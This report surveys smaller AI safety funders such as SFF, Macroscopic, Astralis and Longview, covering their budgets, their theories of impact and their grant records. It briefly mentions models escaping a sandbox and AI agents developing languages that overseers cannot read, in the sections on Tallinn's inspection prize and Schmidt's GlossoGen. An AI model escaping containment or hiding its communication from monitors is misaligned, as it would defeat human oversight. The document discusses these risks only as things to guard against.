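# What smaller AI safety funders believe works, and how their grants compare

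## Who the smaller funders are and what they disagree about

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. AI companies do some of this work, and governments pay for some. Much of the rest, such as independent research, training for newcomers, think tanks, and campaigns for new laws, depends on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. It mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is now entering the field with an estimated $250 million for 2026.

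Besides these two, there are a dozen or so smaller funders. They broadly agree that advanced AI could go very badly. They disagree about which work would help, how to treat the companies building it, and what sort of person deserves a grant.

### From premise to result

A funder's theory of impact is its account of the steps from a grant to lower risk or a better outcome from AI. Every grantmaker has one, though few write it down in full. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) gives a fairly complete example. It is a call for proposals from Astralis Foundation, a British fund with a Swedish sister foundation, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. The call offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and closed on 23 October 2026.

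The premise is that the United States and China dominate AI but other capable countries still have leverage. Some make parts of the chip supply chain or host data centres. Some could test AI systems independently, or act as neutral parties checking that the great powers keep an agreement. Astralis also claims that AI is more likely to turn out safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. The money goes to researchers, writers, builders and conveners. Their work is meant to help governments recognise the stakes, build leverage and use it to make AI safer, and to help the great powers coordinate.

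A grant under this call might fund a team studying how a neutral country could verify a US-Chinese agreement on AI. The grant will produce little more than a good report unless the team finds a method that works, a government adopts it, Washington and Beijing want an agreement, and the agreement binds the companies that matter. A funder who thinks AI will transform the world within two or three years may doubt that diplomacy can move in time. Another may accept the timing but think the real obstacle is that nobody knows how to make the systems safe. Both could decline the proposal even if they agree that the team is excellent.

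A grant's counterfactual impact is what it changes compared with what would have happened without it, including whether someone else would have paid for the same work. For a small funder, this depends heavily on what the largest funders are doing. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, has stopped funding some areas, so other funders' grants can make more of a difference there.

### The funders and their budgets

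The fullest public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is one of the funders, a website where people post projects and donors fund them publicly. The table uses the bulletin's figures and adds the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a research and advocacy organisation that also makes grants, which Manifund lists separately. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

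| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coefficient Giving (yardstick)* | *$409M* | *232* | *about $1B* | *Staff, mainly for Good Ventures* |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | — | $200M | Donors, on staff advice; staff for its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | — | up to $100M | Staff |
| Astralis Foundation | — | — | about $100M | Staff, spending pooled gifts |
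| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | 88 | $64M | Donors, on the advice of part-time evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | Each donor, with or without evaluators' advice |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15M | — | $40M | JueYan Zhang, who runs it |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | Staff, through calls for proposals |
| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | 17 | $11M | Staff |
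| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | — | about $10M | A team of four led by its founders |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | Individual donors and regrantors |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | One full-time head, with part-time advisers |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $7.1M | 8 | — | The institute itself |

The figures in the 2026 column are uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and in later materials it promised only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The $40 million for AISTOF is based on private communications, while the estimate in Manifund's own grants database, Trace, is $25 million. Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60 million by August, but grantees may not have received it by then. For GTR, the fund of the German technology investor Jan Beckers, Manifund spread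 a €50 million pledge over its stated three to seven years. BlueDot, a training organisation that began granting at scale only in 2026, had given away $9.15 million by 1 November, and Manifund projected the full-year figure from that.

Some totals also include work outside AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its areas, including animal welfare. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million in recommendations that year as AI, with most of the rest going to biosecurity and other causes such as fertility and longevity. The table is therefore good for comparing orders of magnitude, but not for ranking funds with similar totals.

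In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient reported committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and said it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Those sums cover technical safety, security and field-building. The $409 million in the table is Manifund's sum of two public grant lists, which have a wider scope but omit some large grants.

This growth is why a fund moving $100 million a year now counts as small. That amount is comparable to Coefficient's $168 million in 2024, but only a tenth of $1 billion. The known 2025 giving of all the smaller funders in the table totals roughly $164 million. Coefficient recently approved a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. One Coefficient employee may handle as much money as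 an entire smaller fund. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

Even so, the smaller funders matter more than they did. Their expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $600 million, more than half of Coefficient's, though some of that is counted twice because the same money can pass through two rows of the table. Some rows also share major donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was SFF's only funder until 2026 and is also among the main backers of Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient, has joined him in funding both. SFF recommended $63.13 million in its main 2026 round, of which Manifund attributes $34.10 million to Tallinn and $29.03 million, nearly half, to Moskovitz.

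### Donors, advisers, pooled funds and platforms

Whose beliefs does a grant record reveal? It depends on what kind of funder made the grants.

Some funders are donors who give their own money, including Tallinn, Moskovitz, Beckers and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences with Wendy Schmidt. Most of them leave the choice of grants largely to other people. Macroscopic is close to this type. It does not seek outside donations and finds most of its grants through its own research.

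Advisers recommend grants, but their clients make the final decision. Longview, the clearest case, designs giving strategies for philanthropists who give at least $1 million a year and runs private funds for donors giving more than $100,000. If its record leans towards some kind of work, an outsider usually cannot tell whether its staff favour that work or its clients asked for it. The same ambiguity applies to Coefficient Giving on a larger scale. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures.

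Donors to a pooled fund let other people choose the grants. Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and its staff pick the grants. AISTOF and the Transformative AI Fund work in a similar way. For these funds, the record contains a good deal about the few people in charge, while the donors' beliefs show mostly in their choice of fund.

Platforms leave funding decisions to their users. On Manifund, donors can back a project directly or give a budget to a regrantor, who chooses the grants. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026 by the team that runs the discussion site LessWrong, lets donors rank projects, or rank evaluators whose lists they are willing to follow. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million to give and wants the project to get up to $100,000, while a second has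 $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), the platform's founder, Oliver Habryka, answered a question about what kinds of projects it would fund with "That's not up to us!" This is true of the rules but slightly understates his influence, since he recruits evaluators and is one himself. By the post's estimate, donors need about 50 hours to choose projects directly, about 10 to decide which evaluators to trust, and as little as two or three if they bring their own evaluator. Busy donors will presumably defer to evaluators, who collect a 2 per cent fee on the money they direct. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that its first round was decided.

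SFF falls between a donor's fund and a platform. Its evaluators, or Recommenders, score applications through a procedure called the S-process. Software turns the scores into proposed grants, which the donors can adjust.

### The four questions

The funders disagree first about how to weigh technical research against policy and advocacy. Technical research is scientific work on making AI systems safe or measuring their dangers. Policy research means studying and designing rules for AI without campaigning for them, and advocacy means trying to get rules adopted or change opinion through lobbying, public campaigns or protest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes examples of each: $548,000 for METR, which tests what AI models can do; $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute; and $516,000 for Encode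 AI, which campaigns for legislation. The choice depends largely on whether companies would use better safety methods if they had them. A funder who thinks they would has good reason to pay for technical research, while one who expects competition to push safety aside will want binding rules first.

Policy research and advocacy need to be considered separately because many funders are comfortable with one and wary of the other, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Most of SFF's 2025 grants were general support, which recipients may spend on any of their work, so a think tank can use the same grant to write reports and brief legislators.

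A second question is whether to fund field-building or direct work. Field-building means training, recruiting, connecting and housing people so that more of them can do safety work, while direct work is the research, policy or advocacy itself. In the same SFF round, $289,000 went to MATS Research, which trains new researchers, and $1,133,000 went to Palisade Research, which investigates dangerous AI behaviour. The argument for field-building is that one good programme can produce many researchers. The argument against it is mostly about time, since someone who starts retraining in 2026 may do little of value before 2028. Coefficient Giving sees timing as a reason to give now, because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money worth more to them today than in two years. That is a good reason to give soon, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money between training and people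 who are ready to work today.

Funders also disagree about how to deal with the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A funder can invest in the labs, collaborate with them, keep its distance, or pay people to oppose them. Those who favour closeness think it gives them influence and access to the systems that matter. Critics answer that a funder with a financial stake in a lab will hesitate to back rules that would hurt that lab. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would donate its equity in the for-profit AI companies it backs to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in them when it funds policy work.

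Finally, the funders differ in how willing they are to fund unconventional or confrontational people, such as a researcher with no degree and a strange theory, or an activist who insults the labs by name. A funder who screens for respectability will miss some of the best work, but a grantee's conduct can damage the funder and its other grantees. Lightcone Commons complains on its site that funders "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", and it doesn't let any donor or evaluator block another donor's grant.

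A funder's answer to one question doesn't determine its answers to the others. For example, a funder could pay for lobbying and also own shares in a lab, or avoid politics entirely and back very odd researchers.

### Charities and advocacy groups in US tax law

American tax law complicates any comparison of research with advocacy. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts, which can save a rich donor roughly a third of the amount given. In exchange, the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. Charities that choose a fixed spending test may spend a sliding share of their budget on lobbying, up to $1 million a year. Advocacy organisations are usually 501(c)(4) groups, which may lobby without limit in pursuit of their purpose and may do some election work, as long as election work is not their main activity.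 Donors cannot deduct gifts to these groups as charitable contributions.

Giving the same million dollars to a 501(c)(4) therefore costs a donor more. Money already in a private foundation is even more restricted. The foundation can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, but it faces a penalty tax if it earmarks a grant for lobbying. Many organisations respond by setting up two legal entities. SFF's 2025 list has separate entries for the Center for AI Safety ($289,000) and its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000). Habryka's platform has two channels for a similar reason. A nonprofit handles charitable donations, and a company signs the contracts for grants to everyone else, including 501(c)(4) groups, for-profit firms and individuals.

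A foundation may make no lobbying grants because it thinks lobbying is useless or because its money can't legally be spent on it. Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR are based in Europe, under other countries' charity laws, which makes comparing funders even harder.

### What evidence there is

Several kinds of evidence help answer the four questions. Funders publish their beliefs, and many also publish their grants. In SFF's rounds, several evaluators consider the same applicants, which is the closest this field has to a controlled comparison. Other evidence includes counts of the staff a funder assigns to each kind of work and accounts from applicants it turned down. A few refused, blocked or withdrawn grants have become public, usually because someone was angry about them. Investments and partnerships show how a funder deals with the frontier labs when its own money or access is at stake.

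## What the funders say they believe

Each funder's theory of impact consists of a premise about the danger, an activity it funds and a result it expects. Funders mainly publish the activity, and they tend to mix the belief that certain work makes AI less dangerous with the belief that their money does more there than someone else's would. These beliefs can lead to different grants, because a fund may sensibly pay for its second choice when a richer funder already covers its first.

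### Tallinn's plan to slow AI down

Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), has published an unusually specific list of priorities. In Manifund's summary, half are restrictions on AI: datacenter certifications, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and off-switches. The other half are meant to set an example of good uses: AI that assists human intelligence, AI for healthcare, "positive moralities", safety specifications, and controls built into hardware.

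The restrictions would act at different points. Certification would require owners of large data centres to meet conditions before using them for powerful AI, and speed limits would slow development. A veto committee could block a dangerous project before it began, while an off-switch would let people shut systems down afterwards. Liability laws work more indirectly, by making developers pay for the harm they cause. Enforcing the restrictions may depend most on the hardware controls, which Tallinn lists under constructive work, because a speed limit is hard to enforce if nobody can tell what the chips are doing.

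The premise is that AI development could end in human extinction and that companies won't slow down enough by themselves. Tallinn told the BBC in early December 2026 that extinction could come within years if AI slips out of human control, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). He argued that developers increasingly use AI to create further AI capabilities, and that models could begin improving themselves without human help. He wants a moratorium on further training, during which people could keep using existing models while they prepare the next steps more carefully. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying of AI training, "That process needs to stop".

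The plan depends most on governments. Several, almost certainly including those of the United States and China, would have to adopt restrictions and enforce them on companies that have strong reasons to evade them. Tallinn told the BBC that no government had yet understood what could happen if AI stays unregulated. He saw some movement, though, and pointed to the Trump administration's decision to block the release of an advanced Anthropic model.

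A moratorium goes further than most of the published list, such as liability and labelling rules, which would let companies keep training new models. It is also unclear exactly what Tallinn wants to stop, since International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) describes a moratorium on frontier models, which would not cover smaller ones.

The list may no longer reflect his thinking. When a critic complained online that its restrictions would put little pressure on AI companies, Tallinn replied that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update. He had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. His reply shows that other people help write the list, though he didn't quite admit that it was too soft.

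Tallinn's priorities also don't bind the people who recommend his grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes them as a guide and tells its evaluators that they may support work outside the list. Its Speculators, who hold budgets for quick early grants, weigh SFF's mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own reasoning about what makes a strong grant. A Speculator's approval guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, so most of the grants pass through two stages of judgement by people other than Tallinn.

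Some of the 2026 recommendations fit the list closely. They include $274,000 for the hardware security company TamperSec, $297,000 for a healthcare AI project at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1,017,000 of Tallinn's money for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Others don't fit at all, such as $19,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

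### A prize for inspections and a bet on better humans

Through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn is also offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised Peer-Assisted" inspections between frontier labs, which would need the companies' cooperation. Experts from one company would help inspect another for security risks that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from the lab or models escaping from a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them.

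Tallinn guarantees the first $5 million. He will add one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million, so $10 million from others would bring the prize to its full $20 million.

A prize pays whoever gets the inspections started, so the funder needs less confidence in any particular organisation than it would for an ordinary grant. The prize still depends on rival companies letting each other's experts in. For companies with annual revenues in the billions, even $20 million is a small incentive to expose trade secrets. The money may matter more to the nonprofit or the individual staff members who arrange the deal.

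The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added three themed rounds in 2026, each with a planned budget of $2 million to $4 million, and gave a reason for each. The round for human self-enhancement is the most closely tied to AI risk. SFF warns that AI could entirely replace the human species, and argues that more intelligent humans could keep pace with it. If Tallinn is right that disaster could come within years, research on enhancing human intelligence will probably arrive too late unless something else slows AI down first. The enhancement grants therefore make most sense alongside the moratorium, which would give the research more time.

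The argument for the animal welfare round has more steps. SFF's organisers think that the moral frameworks people develop now, including the weight they give to animals' interests, may influence AI systems' values through the norms, laws and training objectives people set for them. Better treatment of animals might then lead to AI that treats all sentient life more kindly. The doubtful step is the one from human attitudes to AI values, but SFF also believes that animals matter for their own sake, so the grants needn't depend on that step alone. On climate change, SFF concedes that AI's current effect on the environment is tiny on a global scale. With all three themes, SFF also aimed to diversify the kinds of organisations it funds, which reflects a belief about its portfolio more than about AI.

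### Freedom, fairness and the control of AI

Even if AI stays under human control, there is still the question of which humans will control it. SFF addresses this question through two special tracks in its main round. The Freedom Track is based on the premise that AI could concentrate authority in governments or corporations that suppress speech, hoard resources and perpetuate tyranny. The Fairness Track is based on the concern that AI could enrich a privileged few while exposing everyone else to the risks.

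The University of Southern California's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a 2025 notice to academics, already listed nearly the same objectives. The freedom objectives are free speech, privacy, private property and freedom of association. For fairness, SFF wanted work that would empower the global majority, resist monopolies in advanced AI, prevent conflicts rooted in discrimination, and bring more kinds of people into the governance of AI. SFF expected both kinds of work to lead to a world in which no small group can use AI to dominate the rest. Whether a few million dollars can achieve this depends on grantees' influence over the companies and states that already hold most of the power.

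These aims are in some tension with Tallinn's restrictions. A committee that can veto AI projects, or an authority that can switch AI off, would itself concentrate power. In its 2026 call for the Freedom Track, SFF also asks for work that preserves the sovereignty of self-governing territories, so that humanity can try different approaches to regulating technology. A worldwide moratorium would prevent that. SFF makes an exception for actions that harm other territories, which would cover a country building an AI that could kill everyone. So the two positions are consistent if the danger is as great as Tallinn believes. Someone who accepted the freedom argument but thought extinction unlikely would have to reject much of his list.

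SFF's planned budgets and its later track totals are both poor guides to how it ranks these concerns. SFF planned $10 million to $20 million and six evaluators for the Main Track, and $2 million to $4 million and three evaluators each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. By mid-October 2026, Manifund reports, the Freedom Track stood at $31.22 million, the Main Track at $13.49 million and the Fairness Track at $8.02 million. The Freedom Track's larger total doesn't show that SFF thought freedom mattered most, because evaluators in every track could consider all eligible applications, and Freedom Track money could go to work with little connection to freedom.

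Astralis Foundation also wants to spread influence over AI, mainly to more regions. It funds AI safety expertise and international cooperation in Asia, including China, and Europe's ability to advance AI, keep it safe and govern it. Grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Like its call for proposals on middle powers, this plan depends most on whether well-informed officials in Singapore or Brussels can change what American and Chinese companies do.

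Macroscopic is worried about bad outcomes that could happen even if AI stays under human control. Manifund lists Macroscopic's three AI concerns as misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Misuse is a concern because an obedient AI can be very useful to a malicious person. The concern about AI welfare is that AI systems might have experiences of their own and could suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers. The third concern is that several powerful systems, each acting for a different company or state, might threaten or fight one another instead of reaching a bargain that leaves them all better off.

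The shared belief seems to be that preventing an AI takeover isn't enough to make the future good. Macroscopic therefore aims for better outcomes as well as lower risk. Its case for work on AI welfare and cooperation depends on whether people can already influence how future systems are treated and how they behave, before anyone knows much about how those systems will work. A funder who expects humans to lose control altogether would consider much of this work premature, since guidelines on AI welfare would not influence an AI that had taken over.

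### Academic science and alignment theory

Schmidt Sciences and ILIAD both favor research, but of different kinds. Schmidt Sciences funds academics through calls for proposals on set subjects. Its 2026 calls covered the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and the safety of systems of many interacting AI agents. In September it also released GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents develop to communicate with each other. This matters for safety because people will struggle to monitor what agents are planning if the agents invent a language that people can't read.

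Schmidt believes engineers can't make AI trustworthy without understanding it better, and expects the research to produce knowledge that developers and regulators will use. The weak point is whether they will use it, because university researchers don't control how companies train their models, and academic work can be slow for a field in which the leading models change every few months. Schmidt's own schedule is a small sign of that slowness. Manifund notes that decisions on two calls were due in summer 2026, but Schmidt had announced no awards from them by 1 November.

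ILIAD wants deeper theory, and supports individuals and organisations that could "raise the scientific standard of foundational AI alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. ILIAD earlier called for theory-driven work on ReLU networks, a common and mathematically simple kind of neural network, but has since replaced that call with an open call for research projects. Besides money, it may offer research advice, introductions to collaborators or help with a research plan.

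Its reasoning is presumably that present methods work by trial and error, and that errors will be too dangerous once AI is powerful enough. A good theory would let researchers predict how a system will behave before building it. To reduce risk, the theory must arrive in time and apply to the messy systems that companies train. These conditions conflict, because the simple networks that mathematicians can analyse soonest are the least like a frontier model.

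Both funders think better science leads to safer AI, but they disagree about where to find the scientists. Schmidt works mainly through universities. ILIAD explicitly welcomes people without conventional academic careers because it believes some of the best theorists are among them.

### Advantages a small funder can claim

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) has one of the shortest published theories, which is that it moves fast to fill time-sensitive gaps. This is almost entirely a belief about the fund's own advantage, and it is compatible with nearly any view of what makes AI safe. For example, a fast grant could keep a research team together for another month or help a campaign group before a vote. The approach works only if a few weeks matter for many good opportunities and JueYan Zhang, who runs the fund, can recognise them without a long investigation.

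Many other funders are fast too. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide its smallest grants. The German GTR AI Safety Fund aims to respond within 21 days, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) pays most of its Speculation Grants within a month of approval. SFF's roughly 40 Speculators have about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the programme began. Speed was probably a rarer advantage when AISTOF started in 2023. AISTOF has also joined Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft and OpenAI in a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, run by the UK AI Security Institute. That may be an excellent use of money, but it isn't obvious that only a fast, flexible fund could have met this need.

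GTR says it funds people rather than set projects. Its interests range from loss of control and cyberattacks to international agreements, concentrated power and AI's gradual effects on how people develop and behave, so it is hard to tell which danger GTR thinks is worst. It seems to believe that capable people are scarce and will find useful work themselves if someone supports them early. At the launch its managing director, Lisa Beckers, called for a larger AI safety workforce and for more funding from independent sources to pay for it. This approach depends on choosing the right people, which GTR begins to do from a CV and a proposal of one to three pages.

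Longview Philanthropy's advantage is its research for donors who have money but little time. It says it examines an organisation's budget, track record and chances of being funded by someone else. The last matters most for counterfactual impact. Longview says that in 2025 its AI team backed underfunded areas such as American policy advocacy and helped start new fields, including digital sentience and hardware-enabled mechanisms (checks or limits built into AI chips). But Longview's approach works only if donors take the advice and would otherwise have given less or given to something worse.

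Longview made its most public case for its grants through the Emerging Challenges Fund, which anyone could support. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, about 2 per cent of the more than $75 million that Longview directed across all its causes. Longview is now closing the fund. It shares its reasoning for the other 98 per cent mainly with a small number of wealthy clients.

| Funder | What it expects to help | The advantage it claims or implies |
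|---|---|---|
| SFF, for Tallinn | Slower AI development; power spread more widely; good uses of AI | Independent evaluators; matching offers that draw in other donors |
| Macroscopic | Less misuse; care for AI welfare; cooperation between AI systems | Its own research into possible grants |
| Astralis | Expertise and cooperation in Asia and Europe | Neglected regions; independence |
| Schmidt Sciences | Scientific understanding of AI | Links with universities |
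| ILIAD | A sound theory of alignment | An eye for unconventional researchers; research advice |
| GTR | More capable people working on many risks | Early support; independent capital |
| AISTOF | Left open | Speed |
| Longview | Varies with the fund and client | Research on behalf of busy donors |

Comparative advantage can be a good reason for a small fund to choose a grant it thinks does less good per dollar, if large funders are less likely to pay for that work. Suppose a small fund thinks $1 million of technical research does 10 units of good, and $1 million spent training officials in Asia does 6. It also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a large funder would pay for the research anyway, but only a 30 per cent chance for the training. Counting only the good that wouldn't happen otherwise, the research grant is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and the training grant 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so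 the fund should pay for the training.

However, a large funder that no longer has to pay for a grant can spend the money on something else. Suppose it would spend the saved million on work that does 5 units of good. The research grant then gains another 0.8 × 5 = 4 units, for a total of 6. The training grant gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, for a total of 5.7, so research comes out slightly ahead. In this example, training is the better choice only if the large funder's next-best use of the money does less than 4.4 units of good per million. A fund that specialises in neglected work is therefore relying on an assumption about how good other funders' next grants would be, and funders seldom state that assumption.

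"Neglected" here can't mean that nobody else is interested, since two of Astralis's named grantees also appear in SFF's 2026 recommendations: the Singapore AI Safety Hub, with $474,000 from Tallinn, and the Simon Institute, with $143,000. Astralis may well have reached them earlier or given more.

### Where the theories conflict

Many of the differences between these funders are divisions of labour, because one funder's success wouldn't make another's grants fail. If Astralis builds up a strong safety institute in Singapore, that wouldn't undermine AISTOF's grants. Better alignment theory from ILIAD would help Schmidt's academics and might give Tallinn's regulators something more precise to require. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's trustworthy AI programme, so he evidently sees no contradiction between quick grants and academic science.

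By the same test, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences do conflict. According to Manifund, Schmidt's AI funding outside its safety programme concentrates on beneficial uses of AI and on accelerating AI capabilities, while Tallinn wants further training to stop. A moratorium might still allow some of Schmidt's projects, since scientists could apply existing models to their fields, but the two funders can't both get what they want on capabilities. Astralis's support for AI progress in Europe could also conflict with a moratorium. One that kept countries in their current positions would leave Europe behind the United States and China, and more progress in Europe would add another competitor that any moratorium would have to cover.

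A second conflict concerns how widely to share power over AI. SFF's Fairness Track and Astralis both want more people and countries to have a say, but restrictions are easier to enforce when a few companies in a few countries do all the dangerous work. A funder can want more people to have a say in the rules without wanting more people to be able to build powerful systems. The words "access" and "capacity" could refer to either, and which one a grant spreads determines whether it makes a moratorium easier or harder.

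Funders also disagree about timing. Short timelines weaken the case for developing new theories as much as the case for training newcomers, while someone who expects decades will find emergency grants wasteful. Like Coefficient Giving, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for giving now, even if a lot of new funding is coming.

### Answers to awkward questions

Funders write these statements for applicants, who need to know what to propose, and donors, who want a reason to give. Neither group has much use for a list of what the funder has decided against, so Tallinn's list has eleven items in no clear order, and GTR names at least six areas of concern. An applicant can't tell from either which item the funder would cut first if money ran short. A funder can also change a statement without explaining why. Schmidt Sciences now calls its AI Safety Science programme the Science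 of Trustworthy AI, which could reflect a change in its beliefs or only in its wording.

Comments and interviews are often more revealing, because someone else picks the questions. Tallinn answered several in the discussion under a post about his giving. He had donated $51 million in 2024. His pledge was to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at its lowest price that year, which came to $42 million. The minimum therefore depended on the price of ether rather than on an estimate of how much good work there was to fund.

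In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, a reader asked Tallinn, one of the field's largest donors, whether he had a plan for spending his money before AI transformed the world. He answered that he had none and that his timelines were quite uncertain. Even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, he wrote, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on". He sounds less confident here than in the list of priorities. Elsewhere he has complained of "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether a grant does good or harm, and said that SFF's evaluators regularly debate it. His call for a moratorium came later, so he may have become surer since, though a donor who wants AI training to stop still has to work out which organisation could bring that about.

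Tallinn described one experiment as a way to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested". SFF's matching pledges have a similar purpose. A donor in the round promises to match outside gifts to an organisation, for example at two dollars for every one, up to a fixed amount. SFF hopes that bringing in other donors will leave its grantees less dependent on it.

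Another reader wondered why Tallinn, an Estonian, gave so much of his money in the United States. Tallinn said this mostly reflected where the options were, with some "path-dependency". When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford, so he found his collaborators there.

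## What grant records show about research, policy and advocacy

Grant records are better evidence of a funder's priorities than its published statements, if it is clear what each grant pays for, because a funder can praise any kind of work but has limited money to give. Most records give only a name, an amount and a few words of purpose, so classifying a grant depends on what an outsider knows about the recipient.

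### Sorting a grant that pays for several things

In 2025 SFF recommended $919,000 of general support for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with a base in Berkeley. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the organisation's plans for its money from all sources. FAR.AI planned to grow its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a division to help policymakers check AI developers' safety claims, train more than 20 fellows a year, and run more workshops. These plans span technical research, policy research and field-building, and SFF's record does not show how much of the $919,000 was for each.

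One way to handle such grants is to calculate a low and a high figure for each category. The low figure for technical research, for example, includes only grants to recipients that do little else, while the high figure includes grants to every recipient that does a substantial amount of it. FAR.AI's $919,000 grant counts toward three of the high figures and none of the low ones. If the recipients are categorized correctly, the true amount for each category lies between its two figures.

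In one count of SFF's 2025 grants by cause, AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million (about $29.4 million on average), and biosecurity received between $2.3 million and $2.9 million (about $2.6 million on average). Another $2.1 million went to various causes and $0.2 million to other global catastrophic risks. The author looked at the websites of 89 organisations, considered only their work from the past two years, and assigned each organisation one or two causes.

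Averaging the low and high figures assigns half of every two-cause grant to each cause, because such a grant adds nothing to a cause's low figure and its full amount to the high one. The split is arbitrary for any one organisation, but it matters little here because only about $2.5 million of the $34.2 million counted went to organisations with two causes. Kinds of work overlap far more than causes do, so a count by kind of work gives much wider ranges.

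### SFF's twenty largest grants of 2025

The twenty largest recommendations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list total $20.05 million, or 58 per cent of the round's $34.33 million. The amounts below come from the list's total-funding column, which combines recommendations from all SFF tracks.

| Recipient | Amount | Main work | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Forecasts of AI development | Policy research or advocacy |
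| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | Opinion polls, pressure for regulation | Advocacy |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 | The case for an international halt, and ways to enforce one | Policy research or advocacy |
| SecureDNA | $1,500,000 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Other |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | LessWrong and a conference venue | Field-building |
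| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | Technical research or advocacy |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Think-tank studies | Policy research |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | Fellowships and alignment research | Technical research or field-building |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Research, governance, training, workshops | Technical research, policy research or field-building |
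| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Training and funding for journalists | Field-building or other |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | Technology think tank | Policy research or advocacy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | Lobbying | Advocacy |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Policy studies and fellowships | Policy research or field-building |
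| SecureBio | $754,000 | Biosecurity, including tests of AI models | Technical research or other |
| Metaculus | $750,000 | Forecasting website | Other |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | Studies of US-China technology policy | Policy research |
| ACS Research | $706,000 | Research on systems of many AIs and humans | Technical research |
| Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | Fertility technology | Other |
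| Civic AI Security Program | $600,000 | Showing officials and the public what AI can do | Advocacy or other |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Mathematical alignment theory | Technical research |

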